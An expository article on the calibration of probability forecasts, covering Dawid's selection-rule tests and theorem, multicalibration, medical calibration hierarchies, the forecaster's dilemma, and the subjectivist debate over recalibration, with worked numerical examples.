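# Calibration of forecasts within subpopulations: Dawid's criterion, its enforcement and its limits

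## What calibration means and what an average can hide

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. The same definition applies to medical risk scores, banks' models of loan repayment and any other source of stated probabilities. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982) noted that many people treat calibration as a minimum requirement for forecasters, and cited evidence that experienced weather forecasters mostly achieve it.

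A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still make systematic errors in parts of the population. Forecasts of 30% may be right on average because they are too low for one group of patients and too high for another. Statisticians since Dawid have therefore asked for calibration on selected subsets of cases as well. More recently, computer scientists have studied forecasts that are calibrated in many overlapping groups at once, a property they call multicalibration.

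### Forecasts, outcomes and the reliability diagram

Each case has features X, which the forecaster knows when making the forecast, and an outcome Y, which equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast p(X) is a number between 0 and 1. Because Y is always 0 or 1, its average over any set of cases is the proportion in which the event happened, so E[Y] is the event rate in the whole population and E[Y | condition] is the rate among cases that satisfy the condition.

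No single outcome can confirm or refute a forecast of 30%, since the outcome is always 0 or 1. Checking calibration requires many cases, grouped into level sets, each containing all the cases with the same forecast. A reliability diagram plots the event rate in each level set against the forecast. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the forecasts were too low.

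Most statistical models produce forecasts that are nearly all different, so each level set holds a single case. Analysts then pool neighbouring forecasts into bins, and the choice of bins can matter a great deal. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) took daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger from July to September 2016 and drew the reliability diagram with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams differed drastically. They instead assume that the event rate never falls as the forecast rises and fit the best curve under that assumption, which lets the data determine the bins.

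To compress the diagram into one number, analysts use the expected calibration error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives it as a sum over the forecast values v:

ECE = Σ P(p(X) = v) · |v − E[Y | p(X) = v]|

Suppose a forecaster states 20% in 600 cases, and the event occurs in 150 of them, and states 70% in 400 cases, and the event occurs in 240. The event rates are 25% and 60%, the gaps are 5 and 10 points, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Because the calculation uses the absolute value of each gap, an error upward in one level set cannot offset an error downward in another. Errors in different subpopulations can still offset each other within a level set, and the calibration error then omits them.

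### Four definitions

The weakest condition is overall calibration, under which the average forecast equals the event rate:

E[p(X)] = E[Y]

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this global balance. They point out that a modeller can achieve it by shifting the model's intercept, which does not guarantee that any particular forecast value is right.

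Probability calibration is the everyday meaning of the word. Among cases with the same forecast, the event rate equals that forecast:

E[Y | p(X) = v] = v, for every value v in use

Group calibration is the same condition inside a group G, a subset of cases defined by their features:

E[Y | p(X) = v, X in G] = v, for every value v in use in G

Multicalibration is group calibration, up to a stated error, in every group of a given collection. Full conditional calibration goes all the way down to single combinations of feature values:

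E[Y | X = x] = p(x), for every x

Terms for calibration vary between fields. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* uses "marginal calibration" to mean probability calibration. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) uses it to mean only that averages agree, and calls probability calibration "auto-calibration". It also leaves conditions on features out of its hierarchy, following Dawid's 1984 principle that a definition of calibration should refer only to forecasts and outcomes. This keeps the theory tidy, but such a definition cannot detect the error in the following example.

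### A thousand forecasts of 30%

A forecaster states 30% in each of 1,000 cases. Half of the cases belong to group A and half to group B.

| | Cases | Forecast | Events | Event rate | Forecast minus event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 30% | 200 | 40% | −10 points |
| Group B | 500 | 30% | 100 | 20% | +10 points |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 30% | 0 |

Across the whole population, the calibration error is zero and the reliability diagram has a single point, exactly on the diagonal. Yet the forecast is on average 10 percentage points too low for group A and 10 too high for group B. These errors don't appear in the diagram because it pools A with B, and ten million more cases from the same population would leave the point where it is.

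*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* defines the multicalibration error as the largest calibration error over the groups, with each group's gaps weighted by the group's share of the population. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Because of this weighting, the multicalibration error can be small even when the errors in small groups are large. A group that makes up 1% of the population and receives forecasts that are 10 points off contributes only 0.001.

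A forecaster who knows which group each case belongs to can correct the miscalibration by forecasting 40% in A and 20% in B. These forecasts are calibrated in both groups and in the population as a whole.

### Why the implications run one way

Divide the cases with forecast v into parts that do not overlap, G₁, G₂ and so on. The event rate in the level set is the average of the event rates in the parts, weighted by their shares:

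E[Y | p(X) = v] = Σ P(X in Gₖ | p(X) = v) · E[Y | p(X) = v, X in Gₖ]

Group calibration implies probability calibration when the groups divide up the population, because if the cases with forecast v have event rate v in every group, they also have event rate v in the whole population. Averaging over the forecast values then gives E[Y] = E[p(X)], which is overall calibration. Full conditional calibration implies group calibration for any group G defined by features. The cases in G with forecast v consist of complete feature combinations, each with event rate v, so their average event rate is also v.

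The same identity explains why overall calibration does not imply calibration within groups. In the example, 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%, but infinitely many other pairs of rates have the same average. Overall calibration does not imply probability calibration either. A forecaster who states 20% for group A and 40% for group B has an average forecast of 30%, equal to the event rate, but every forecast is 20 points off.

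The argument assumed that the groups don't overlap. When they do, forecasts can be calibrated within every group but not over the whole population. For example, 300 cases might all have a forecast of 30%, with 100 cases only in group C (40 events), 100 only in group D (40 events) and 100 in both (20 events). C and D each have 60 events in 200 cases, so both are calibrated at 30%, but the 300 cases together have 100 events, a rate of about 33%. Including the whole population among the groups that must be calibrated rules this out.

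### A correct group average is a weaker condition

Comparing a group's average forecast with its event rate tests whether E[p(X) | X in G] = E[Y | X in G], which is overall calibration inside the group. Group calibration also conditions on the forecast value. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which introduced multicalibration, draws this distinction.

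In group A, with its 200 events in 500 cases, the forecaster could state 20% for 250 cases and 60% for the other 250, with 100 events in each half. The average forecast and the event rate would both be 40%, so comparing averages would reveal no error. But the 20% forecasts would be 20 points too low and the 60% forecasts 20 points too high. If the forecaster also states a correct 20% throughout group B, both group averages are right, but the forecasts are miscalibrated even when the groups are pooled, because the 20% forecasts now cover 750 cases with 200 events, a rate of about 27%.

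Group calibration rules this out, but it still allows another kind of unfairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that assigns every member of a financially disadvantaged community the group's average probability of repayment. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated within that community, but members who are very likely to repay get the same low forecast as everyone else in it and are denied loans.

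### Calibration is not skill

Applying the lender's method to the whole population gives the standard example of a forecaster who is calibrated but does not distinguish between cases. Dawid considered a forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain. This forecaster has only one level set, whose event rate is the base rate (the event rate in the whole population), so probability calibration holds exactly. The forecaster of the thousand cases does the same. In the terms of Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, such a forecast is ideal relative to trivial information, meaning that it is the best possible forecast for someone who knows nothing about the individual case.

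The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, shows how much accuracy such a forecaster loses. Lower scores are better. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado consider a population in which half the cases have an event rate of 90% and half a rate of 10%. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated, and its squared error is always 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the halves apart and states 90% and 10% is also calibrated, but has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The difference of 0.16 comes from merging unlike cases and is called grouping loss. Recalibration cannot recover it, because recalibration replaces each stated number with a better one, and cases that all received 50% would still all receive the same forecast.

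In the thousand-forecast example the loss is much smaller. The constant forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.21, and forecasts of 40% and 20% score 0.20. An error of 10 points in every group therefore raises the score by only 0.01, which is one reason an overall score is a poor way to find such errors.

Forecasts can also have skill without being calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data from 894 women. The model gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher probability than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one about 91% of the time. But there were 23% more malignant tumours than the forecasts implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would make the forecasts far too low but leave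 the 91% unchanged, because that figure depends only on how the model ranks the women.

### The medical hierarchy

Medical statisticians arrange these conditions in a ladder. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration. Mean calibration is overall calibration, moderate calibration is probability calibration, and strong calibration is full conditional calibration. Only the weak level is new. To test it, the analyst fits a curve with two parameters to the outcomes,

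log-odds of the event = a + b · log-odds of the forecast,

where the log-odds of a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). Weak calibration requires a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme, too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk, which is the usual mark of a model that has fitted the noise in its development data.

Each level of calibration implies those below it. Under moderate calibration the event rate equals the forecast, so the true calibration line has a = 0 and b = 1, as weak calibration requires. Weak calibration implies mean calibration because maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, makes the average fitted probability equal the event rate. A lower level does not imply a higher one. In one simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the modeller left out the logarithm that one predictor needed. The two-parameter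 curve was still perfect on the development data, as it always is for a logistic regression fitted in the standard way, but a flexible curve revealed the error. In another simulation, a model with two coefficients too large and two too small had perfect moderate calibration, but event rates were above the forecasts for some combinations of predictor values and below them for others.

They call strong calibration a utopia. It requires the true model, and a real disease need not follow a logistic regression or any other formula the modeller chooses. The model must get every curved effect and every interaction between predictors right, which is hopeless once some predictors are continuous. Even when the formula is correct, estimates from finite samples produce forecasts that are too extreme, and errors in measuring the predictors distort the coefficients, perhaps differently in each hospital.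 Checking for strong calibration is nearly as hard as achieving it. Four predictors with three values each already make 81 combinations, so in a validation set of 100 patients many combinations contained one person and had an event rate of 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients for development and 10,000 for validation, the points were still off the diagonal, although the model had the correct form. With 10 million of each, the points lay on the diagonal. Even strong calibration is relative to the predictors in the model, since patients who agree on all of them may still differ in risk because of a variable the modeller left out.

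Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend moderate calibration as the goal, and they justify it by its effect on treatment decisions. They measure this effect by net benefit, which is the number of patients treated rightly, minus a penalty for each patient treated needlessly, all divided by the number of patients. If a physician treats everyone whose predicted risk is at least t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). They prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model have an expected net benefit no lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

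The guarantee holds in the thousand cases, but it is modest. At a treatment threshold of 35%, a physician who relies on the constant forecast of 30% treats nobody, for a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone would be worse, with a net benefit of about −0.08. With forecasts of 40% and 20%, the physician treats group A, reaching 200 patients who need treatment and 300 who do not, for a net benefit of about 0.04. The constant forecast is moderately calibrated, so the physician who relies on it does no harm, but 200 people in group A who need treatment go without it.

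Calibration within subgroups lies between the moderate and strong levels. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues suggest separate calibration plots for subgroups, and they give plots by menopausal status for the ovarian tumour model. The earlier paper called comparisons within subgroups insightful but warned that ever finer divisions soon leave too few patients in each. Someone therefore has to choose the subsets, and in 1982 Dawid proposed a rule for which choices are legitimate.

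## Dawid's tests on selected subsets and his theorem

Dawid let a tester choose the test cases using only information the forecaster could have before the outcome. The tester may pick out Mondays, days that follow rain or days with a forecast near 30%, and compare the average forecast on those days with the proportion that turned out wet. Dawid justified this freedom with a theorem showing that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another must be certain that the two numbers will agree in the long run, on every test set chosen this way.

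### Four tests

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, arranged the comparisons into four tests of increasing strictness: overall, probability, subset and information-based calibration. They apply to a long series of cases in a fixed order, such as successive days. For each case the forecaster uses some background information to state a probability, and the information for all the cases together is called the information base. A weather forecaster's information includes the outcomes of earlier days, while the information used to forecast whether a released prisoner will commit a violent act may concern only that prisoner. The tests compare forecasts only with outcomes, so they do not depend on whether "true" probabilities exist.

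Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and on no others. Four forecasters then do as follows on the first three tests.

| Forecaster | Forecast on odd days (wet) | Forecast on even days (dry) | Overall | Probability | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | 70% | 70% | fails | fails | fails |
| Reversed | 30% | 70% | passes | fails | fails |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | passes | passes | fails |
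| Perfect | 100% | 0% | passes | passes | passes |

Half of the days are wet, so only the forecaster who always states 70% fails the test of overall calibration. Even the reversed forecaster, whose forecasts are low before every wet day and high before every dry one, passes.

The reversed forecaster also fails probability calibration, because it rains on all of the days given 30% and on none of the days given 70%. The forecaster who always states 50% still passes.

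For subset calibration, the tester selects some of the days, such as the odd days, without using the outcomes or the forecaster's background information. It always rains on the odd days, but the constant forecaster's average forecast for them is 50%, so this forecaster fails the test. The perfect forecaster gives 100% on each of those days and passes.

In information-based calibration, the tester can select days using anything the forecaster knew when making each forecast. Dawid's example is the Tuesdays on which it had rained on both previous days. The forecasts must agree with the event rate on every subset that can be selected this way. This requirement adds little when the weather strictly alternates, because a forecaster who passes on the odd days and on the even days must already be giving probabilities close to 100% and 0% almost all the time. It matters when the weather has a pattern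 that does not follow the calendar.

### The days after rain

Dawid gave an example of such a pattern in 1982. A forecaster believes that rain falls independently each day with the same unknown chance, and at the start considers every value of that chance equally likely. After n days with r wet ones, the laws of probability then give a forecast for the next day of

(r + 1)/(n + 2).

After 10 days with 3 wet ones, the forecast is 4/12, or 33%. After 1,000 days with 300 wet ones, it is 301/1,002, just over 30%. If the proportion of wet days settles at 30%, the forecasts do too, and eventually they all fall into one level set around 30%, where the event rate is also 30%. The calibration curve is therefore right, and it would be right for almost any weather with a stable long-run frequency of rain. Dawid concluded that the curve is a poor test of the forecaster's belief in independent days.

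Now suppose that the weather is a Markov chain, a process in which tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's state. After a wet day it rains with probability 65%, and after a dry day with probability 15%. In the long run 30% of days are wet, and a typical stretch of 1,000 days, once the forecasts have settled, looks like this:

| Previous day | Days | Forecast | Wet days | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
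| Wet | 300 | 30% | 195 | 65% |
| Dry | 700 | 30% | 105 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 30% |

Dawid's remedy is to select only the days that follow a wet day. The average forecast on these days is still 30%, so the forecaster passes only if it rains as often after a wet day as it does overall. That would be true if the days were independent, but for this Markov chain the forecasts are 35 percentage points too low.

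Selecting days by date would not have revealed the error. The effect of one day's weather on later days halves each day, so the long-run frequency of rain is 30% on any infinite list of dates chosen in advance, such as every second day or every Tuesday. The forecaster therefore passes subset calibration but fails information-based calibration.

### Admissible selection rules

Dawid calls a selection process admissible if the tester can decide on day i − 1 whether day i belongs to the test set, using only what the forecaster knows by then. The tester can fix the whole set at the start or decide each evening whether to include the next day, and can use past weather, forecasts and errors.

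The tester can also select days by their forecasts, because the forecaster states each one before the outcome. Selecting the days with forecasts close to 30% tests probability calibration at 30%, and the tester can narrow this to days that also follow rain. Information-based calibration therefore covers group calibration for every group that the information base can define, and it requires more than a match between each group's average forecast and its event rate.

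The event may change from day to day, provided the forecaster chooses it beforehand. Each evening, for example, a forecaster might state a range that has a 75% probability of containing the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. The ranges differ, but the forecast is always 75%, so the temperature should fall inside the range on 75% of the days in any admissible test set.

The tester must not know more than the forecaster. Someone with satellite images could pick out the days on which a storm was approaching, and a forecaster who had only yesterday's weather would fail on those days for lack of information, even if they had used what they had well. Dawid gives an almost trivial case from criminal justice, a scale that sorts offenders into nine categories of violence risk. If the category is all that a forecaster knows about each person, the forecasts must be the same for everyone in a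 category, and they pass if each one equals the category's actual reoffending rate. The fourth test then amounts to group calibration in nine groups that don't overlap.

### Selecting by outcome and the forecaster's dilemma

If the tester could see the outcomes before choosing which days to test, even well-calibrated forecasts could be made to fail. Selecting only the dry days, for instance, makes the event rate zero whatever the forecaster said. A milder and very common form of the same mistake is to look back at the days on which it rained and ask whether the forecasts for them were high enough.

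A forecaster who understands the Markov weather states a 65% chance of rain after wet days and 15% after dry ones, which are the best possible forecasts given yesterday's weather. Of the 300 wet days, 195 had a forecast of 65% and 105 had one of 15%, an average of 47.5%. Judged on the wet days alone, this forecaster appears to have underestimated the chance of rain by 52.5 points, while someone who states 100% every day appears faultless.

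Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, considers a supermarket that forecasts the expected sales of thousands of items. Actual sales scatter around the forecasts by chance. If the evaluator groups the items by forecast, average sales in each group match the forecast, as they should. If the evaluator groups them by actual sales, the averages no longer match. Items that sold nothing, for example, all had forecasts above zero, so those forecasts were all too high. Items with very high sales tend to have had forecasts that were too low. The average forecast for items with a given sales figure also depends on the whole range of goods. Ten luxury cars in a day probably exceed a small dealer's forecast, whereas ten bottles of orange juice probably fall short of a supermarket's. This average therefore has no general correct value, and a gap between it and actual sales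 is not evidence of bias.

The ranking of forecasters can reverse. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster always forecasts the overall average, 0. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it. The table gives the mean squared errors for all observations and for those above 1.64, roughly the top 5%.

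| Forecaster | All observations | Observations above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme observations. When an observation is large, its unpredictable part was probably large. When the observation is 2, the predictable part averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecasts are about 1.33 too low on average and the extremist's are about 1.17 too high. Selecting cases by forecast instead of by observation removes the extremist's misleading advantage. The observations average 1 both when the perfect forecaster states 1 and when the extremist states 3.5.

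Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The public usually examines forecasts after a disaster. This selects forecasts by outcome, so the best strategy is to always predict disaster. They mention the Italian seismologists tried for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. The dilemma is worst where events are hard to predict. In the simulations, when the predictable part of the outcome was large compared with the unpredictable part, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme observations.

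It is reasonable to care more about floods than about drizzle, and a score can reflect this without rewarding exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that put the weight on thresholds. If each case's score is instead multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best by inflating the probability of the heavily weighted outcomes. One of the recommended scores takes, for each threshold, the squared error of the stated probability that the outcome will not exceed it, and adds up these errors with more weight on high thresholds. Every case counts, including the many in which nothing extreme happened. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. The weighting does not necessarily make it easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. In Lerch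 and colleagues' first simulated comparisons, significance tests with the unweighted logarithmic score generally did at least as well as tests with weighted scores.

### The theorem and its proof

The 1982 theorem is about a single coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability. The usual argument for coherence is that anyone who violates those laws would accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A coherent forecaster has, at least implicitly, one joint probability distribution Π over everything that might be observed. The forecast pᵢ is the probability of rain on day i under Π, given everything the forecaster knows on day i − 1, including all earlier outcomes.

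Let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it does not, and let sᵢ be 1 if the selection rule includes day i and 0 if it does not. The number of selected days up to day k is Nₖ = s₁ + … + sₖ. On those days, the event rate minus the average forecast is

Dₖ = (1/Nₖ) · Σ sᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, k.

Dawid's theorem is that, for any admissible rule, Π gives probability one to the following: if Nₖ grows without limit, Dₖ tends to zero.

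The proof starts by giving each selected day's error a weight of one over the number of days selected so far, that day included:

Xᵢ = sᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)/Nᵢ,

with Xᵢ = 0 as long as the rule has selected nothing. On day i − 1 the forecaster already knows sᵢ, Nᵢ and pᵢ. Only Yᵢ is uncertain, and its expected value is pᵢ, so the expected value of Xᵢ is zero. The running total Uₖ = X₁ + … + Xₖ is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected value tomorrow, given what the forecaster knows today, equals its value today. Admissibility is essential here. If sᵢ could depend on Yᵢ, the expected error on a selected day would in general not be zero.

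The next step limits how far the total can stray. The terms for two different days are uncorrelated, because the forecaster already knows the earlier one at a time when the later one still has expected value zero. The expected square of Uₖ is therefore the sum of the expected squares of its terms. An outcome that is 0 or 1 has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is never more than 1/4, so

E[Uₖ²] ≤ (1/4) · E[Σ sᵢ/Nᵢ²].

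Each selection raises the count by one, so the nonzero terms of the sum are 1, 1/2², 1/3² and so on, whichever days the rule selects. The infinite series of these terms adds up to π²/6. The expected square of Uₖ is therefore at most π²/24, or about 0.41, however many days pass.

A martingale whose expected square stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite limit with probability one, by the martingale convergence theorem. The sum of the Xᵢ therefore converges with probability one.

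Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sequences of numbers, completes the proof. If the sum of aᵢ/bᵢ converges and the positive numbers bᵢ rise to infinity, then (a₁ + … + aₖ)/bₖ tends to zero. Setting aᵢ = sᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) and bᵢ = Nᵢ gives Dₖ → 0. Intuitively, if the forecasts on the selected days stayed 10 percentage points too low on average, the weighted total would grow without bound, roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). That would contradict the previous step, which showed that the total converges.

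Changing the weights shows how fast Dₖ shrinks. Dividing by Nᵢ^(1−α) instead of Nᵢ keeps the sum of squares finite as long as α is below 1/2, and the same argument then shows that Dₖ is at most of order Nₖ^(−α). With α close to 1/2, a hundredfold increase in the number of selected days shrinks this bound almost tenfold. The rate describes the long run and gives no guarantee for any particular number of days. The proof also works for quantities other than outcomes of 0 and 1, such as rainfall in millimetres, as long as the forecasts are of the expected value and the variance stays below some fixed limit.

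The theorem covers each selection rule separately, and hence any list of rules that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It cannot cover every conceivable set of dates at once. Anyone can list the dates on which it rained after the fact, and although the list contains only dates, every forecast below 100% was too low on them. Dawid points to computability theory as a way to make the restriction exact. Computer programs can be numbered, so a coherent forecaster is certain of passing every test whose selection rule a program can carry out on the information base.

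### What the forecaster's certainty is worth

Every probability in the proof comes from Π, the forecaster's own distribution. The theorem therefore establishes what the forecaster must expect, but doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will match the actual weather. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person is coherent, and by the theorem must be certain of being calibrated on every admissible test set, but will probably be wrong within days in a place with ordinary weather.

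Suppose that the weather follows one of the distributions in the forecaster's model, that the forecaster has ruled none of them out in advance, and that enough data would reveal which one it is. Then, under mild technical conditions, the forecasts approach the objective probabilities and are actually calibrated. The forecaster who believed that days were independent had ruled out no value of the chance of rain, but the model did not include the Markov chain.

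In his later paper, Dawid argues that the tests are fair because forecasters are certain they will pass them. If they fail, an event to which they gave probability zero has happened, and this discredits their whole distribution. He calls overall calibration a minimal "sanity check", and the three stricter tests work in the same way. The argument applies only to failure, since a calibrated forecaster may still lack skill.

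### Can a coherent forecaster recalibrate?

In 1982 Dawid drew a more troubling conclusion from the same certainty. Suppose that each evening a forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, a value that the temperature is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Under the forecaster's own distribution, the probability of exceeding the median is always one half given everything known the evening before, so the results must behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. If the temperature exceeds the median on 80 of the first 100 days, the forecaster has seen an event to which they gave a probability of less than one in a billion. A coherent forecaster still cannot react in the natural way, by concluding that the stated medians are too low and giving tomorrow's temperature an 80% chance of exceeding its median. The forecaster already knew those 100 results when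 choosing tomorrow's median and still gave a probability of one half.

Statisticians had long suggested recalibrating forecasts. If it has rained on only 20% of the days when the forecast was 30%, they would change the next forecast of 30% to 20%. Dawid asked how a person can give two probabilities to one event. The usual reply, that 30% was the probability before seeing the calibration record and 20% the probability after it, fails for sequential forecasts because the forecaster had already seen the record before stating 30%. A coherent forecaster can learn from past errors, but the forecast must already reflect what they have learned. A further correction contradicts the distribution that produced the forecast.

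Whether assessors must expect to be calibrated depends on whether they receive feedback. They may, for example, answer a whole list of general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, before learning any of the results. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the theorems for both situations. Assessors who know all earlier outcomes must always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, if the order of the events makes no difference to them, they expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Someone who suspects that their answers might all err in the same direction does not regard them as independent, and can coherently doubt their calibration and correct it later.

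Recalibration also has a practical weakness. Dawid noted that a forecaster may use it to achieve a satisfactory calibration curve and still fail on other admissible test sets. For example, the forecaster who believed in independent days already had the right curve, so recalibration would have changed nothing, and the forecasts for days after rain would have remained 35 points too low. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, later reported a mathematical result that casts doubt on whether calibration curves can be used for recalibration at all.

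For Dawid, the deeper problem was a conflict with Cromwell's rule, the principle that no possible event should have probability zero. The rule needs an exception for idealised events such as a dart hitting one exact point on the board, since infinitely many points cannot all have positive probability. Dawid therefore restricted it to events that nobody could reasonably ignore. Miscalibration is such an event, because it is common in practice and no realistic forecaster is sure of avoiding it. Yet every coherent forecaster must give it probability zero. Dawid wrote that this had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies universally.

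Dawid recommended that forecasters treat their own distribution as doctors would treat a computer system for medical diagnosis, trusting it while it seems to work and modifying or discarding it when its predictions clash with reality. In a finite record, the signal to modify or discard the distribution is the occurrence of an event, preferably chosen in advance, to which it gave a probability close to zero. Dawid admitted that this procedure is incoherent, that he could see no clear logical principles to govern its details, and that it is not guaranteed to improve forecasts.

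### The replies

Kadane accepted the theorem but disputed Dawid's interpretation of it. He argued that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other and does not guarantee that they fit the world. He also argued that no real person has a distribution like Π, because a forecaster would need a perfect memory and would have to anticipate every observation and every new meteorological theory that might ever bear on the forecast, and state beforehand how to respond to each. If somebody could do all this, Kadane saw nothing unreasonable in that person being certain of eventually being calibrated. Such certainty would amount to believing that, in the infinitely distant future, the forecaster will have learned everything about the next day's rain except what is irreducibly random.

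He also asked which finite record should persuade such a forecaster that miscalibration was occurring. No finite run of days determines a long-run limit, and the forecaster has already said how to respond to every possible run, so he seems to have no reason to change anything. This argument defends the ideal forecaster well but does little for a real one. The 80 temperatures above the median don't determine the limit, but a person whose stated probabilities only approximate an imagined Π has good reason to suspect the approximation. Kadane's own point that nobody can write Π down makes Dawid's advice easier to accept, because people who never had a complete distribution can revise their working probabilities after a bad record without abandoning a coherent one.

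*The calibration question* contains another subjectivist answer to a bad record. Forecasters may blame particular bad experiences on luck, but they must weigh this explanation against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate. Dawid wanted a test, chosen in advance, to settle how many bad days a forecaster can blame on luck.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld took up the dispute in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) and argued that calibration is of little use as a standard for coherent forecasters. A coherent forecaster who receives feedback is already certain of being calibrated in the long run, so the criterion gives them no reason to prefer someone else's opinions. In the short run, the criterion gives forecasters an incentive to misstate their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster has stated 50% on ten days, four of which were wet, and now believes that tomorrow's chance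 of rain is 80%. Stating 50% again would probably improve the record, because one more wet day would raise the proportion of wet days among the 50% forecasts from 40% to 45%. Dawid had also considered this kind of cheating and granted that it might work to a limited extent, but said it would not secure calibration on all the other admissible test sets.

Seidenfeld's argument about the long run is sound as far as the forecasters' expectations go, but an outsider can still compare them once the outcomes are known. Before the first day, a person who is sure of rain on odd-numbered days and a forecaster who relies on yesterday's weather are equally certain of passing every test. After a month of ordinary weather, the person who was sure of rain has given probability zero to something that happened. Coherence alone cannot prevent such failures, since Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do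 Not Exist*, proved that no coherent distribution is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, showed that if two forecasters with the same information base pass all the tests, their forecasts must eventually agree.

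## Whether forecasters who pass the same tests must agree

Dawid's 1985 theorem concerns two forecasters who forecast the same sequence of cases from the same information base and use nothing else. Suppose both pass the test of information-based calibration, so that the gap between each forecaster's average forecast and the event rate shrinks to zero in the long run on every subset that the information can define. Their probabilities must then converge to each other. This is surprising because the tests compare averages over large sets of cases, while the conclusion concerns forecasts for single cases. Dawid proposed treating the values on which such forecasters agree as the correct objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes.

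### Selecting the disagreements

Call the two forecasts for case i pᵢ and qᵢ, and choose a margin ε, say 5 percentage points. The tester selects every case in which pᵢ exceeds qᵢ by more than ε. This rule is admissible, because both forecasts depend only on the information base and both forecasters state them before the outcome. On the selected cases,

average of p − average of q > ε,

however many cases there are. If the tester went on selecting cases for ever, calibration would force both averages towards the event rate among the selected cases, and the gap between them would shrink to zero. But the gap always exceeds ε, so the tester must run out of such cases after a finite number. The same argument applies to cases in which qᵢ exceeds pᵢ. From some point on, the two forecasts therefore always lie within ε of each other. Since this is true for every ε, however small, pᵢ − qᵢ tends to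 zero.

In the Markov weather, one forecaster always states 30%, and another states 65% after a wet day and 15% after a dry one. Both pass the tests of overall, probability and subset calibration, so forecasters who pass them can still disagree. But the constant forecaster fails if a tester selects the days on which the constant forecast is the lower of the two, which are exactly the days that follow a wet day.

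### What computability adds

The argument works only if the tester's rule is among the tests that both forecasters have passed. Suppose the cases are tosses of a fair coin. One forecaster always states 50%, and a clairvoyant states 100% before each head and 0% before each tail. The clairvoyant passes every test, because the average of the clairvoyant's forecasts equals the proportion of heads on any set of tosses. The first forecaster also passes every test that uses only earlier tosses, yet the two differ by 50 points on every toss. To tell them apart, a tester would have to select the tosses on which the clairvoyant states 100%, and no rule based on earlier tosses can identify them.

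Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, excludes the clairvoyant by requiring that a computer program can generate each forecaster's probabilities from the information base. The tests are all the selection rules that a program can apply to the same information. A program can then run both forecasting programs and select the cases on which they differ, so the rule in the proof is one of the tests.

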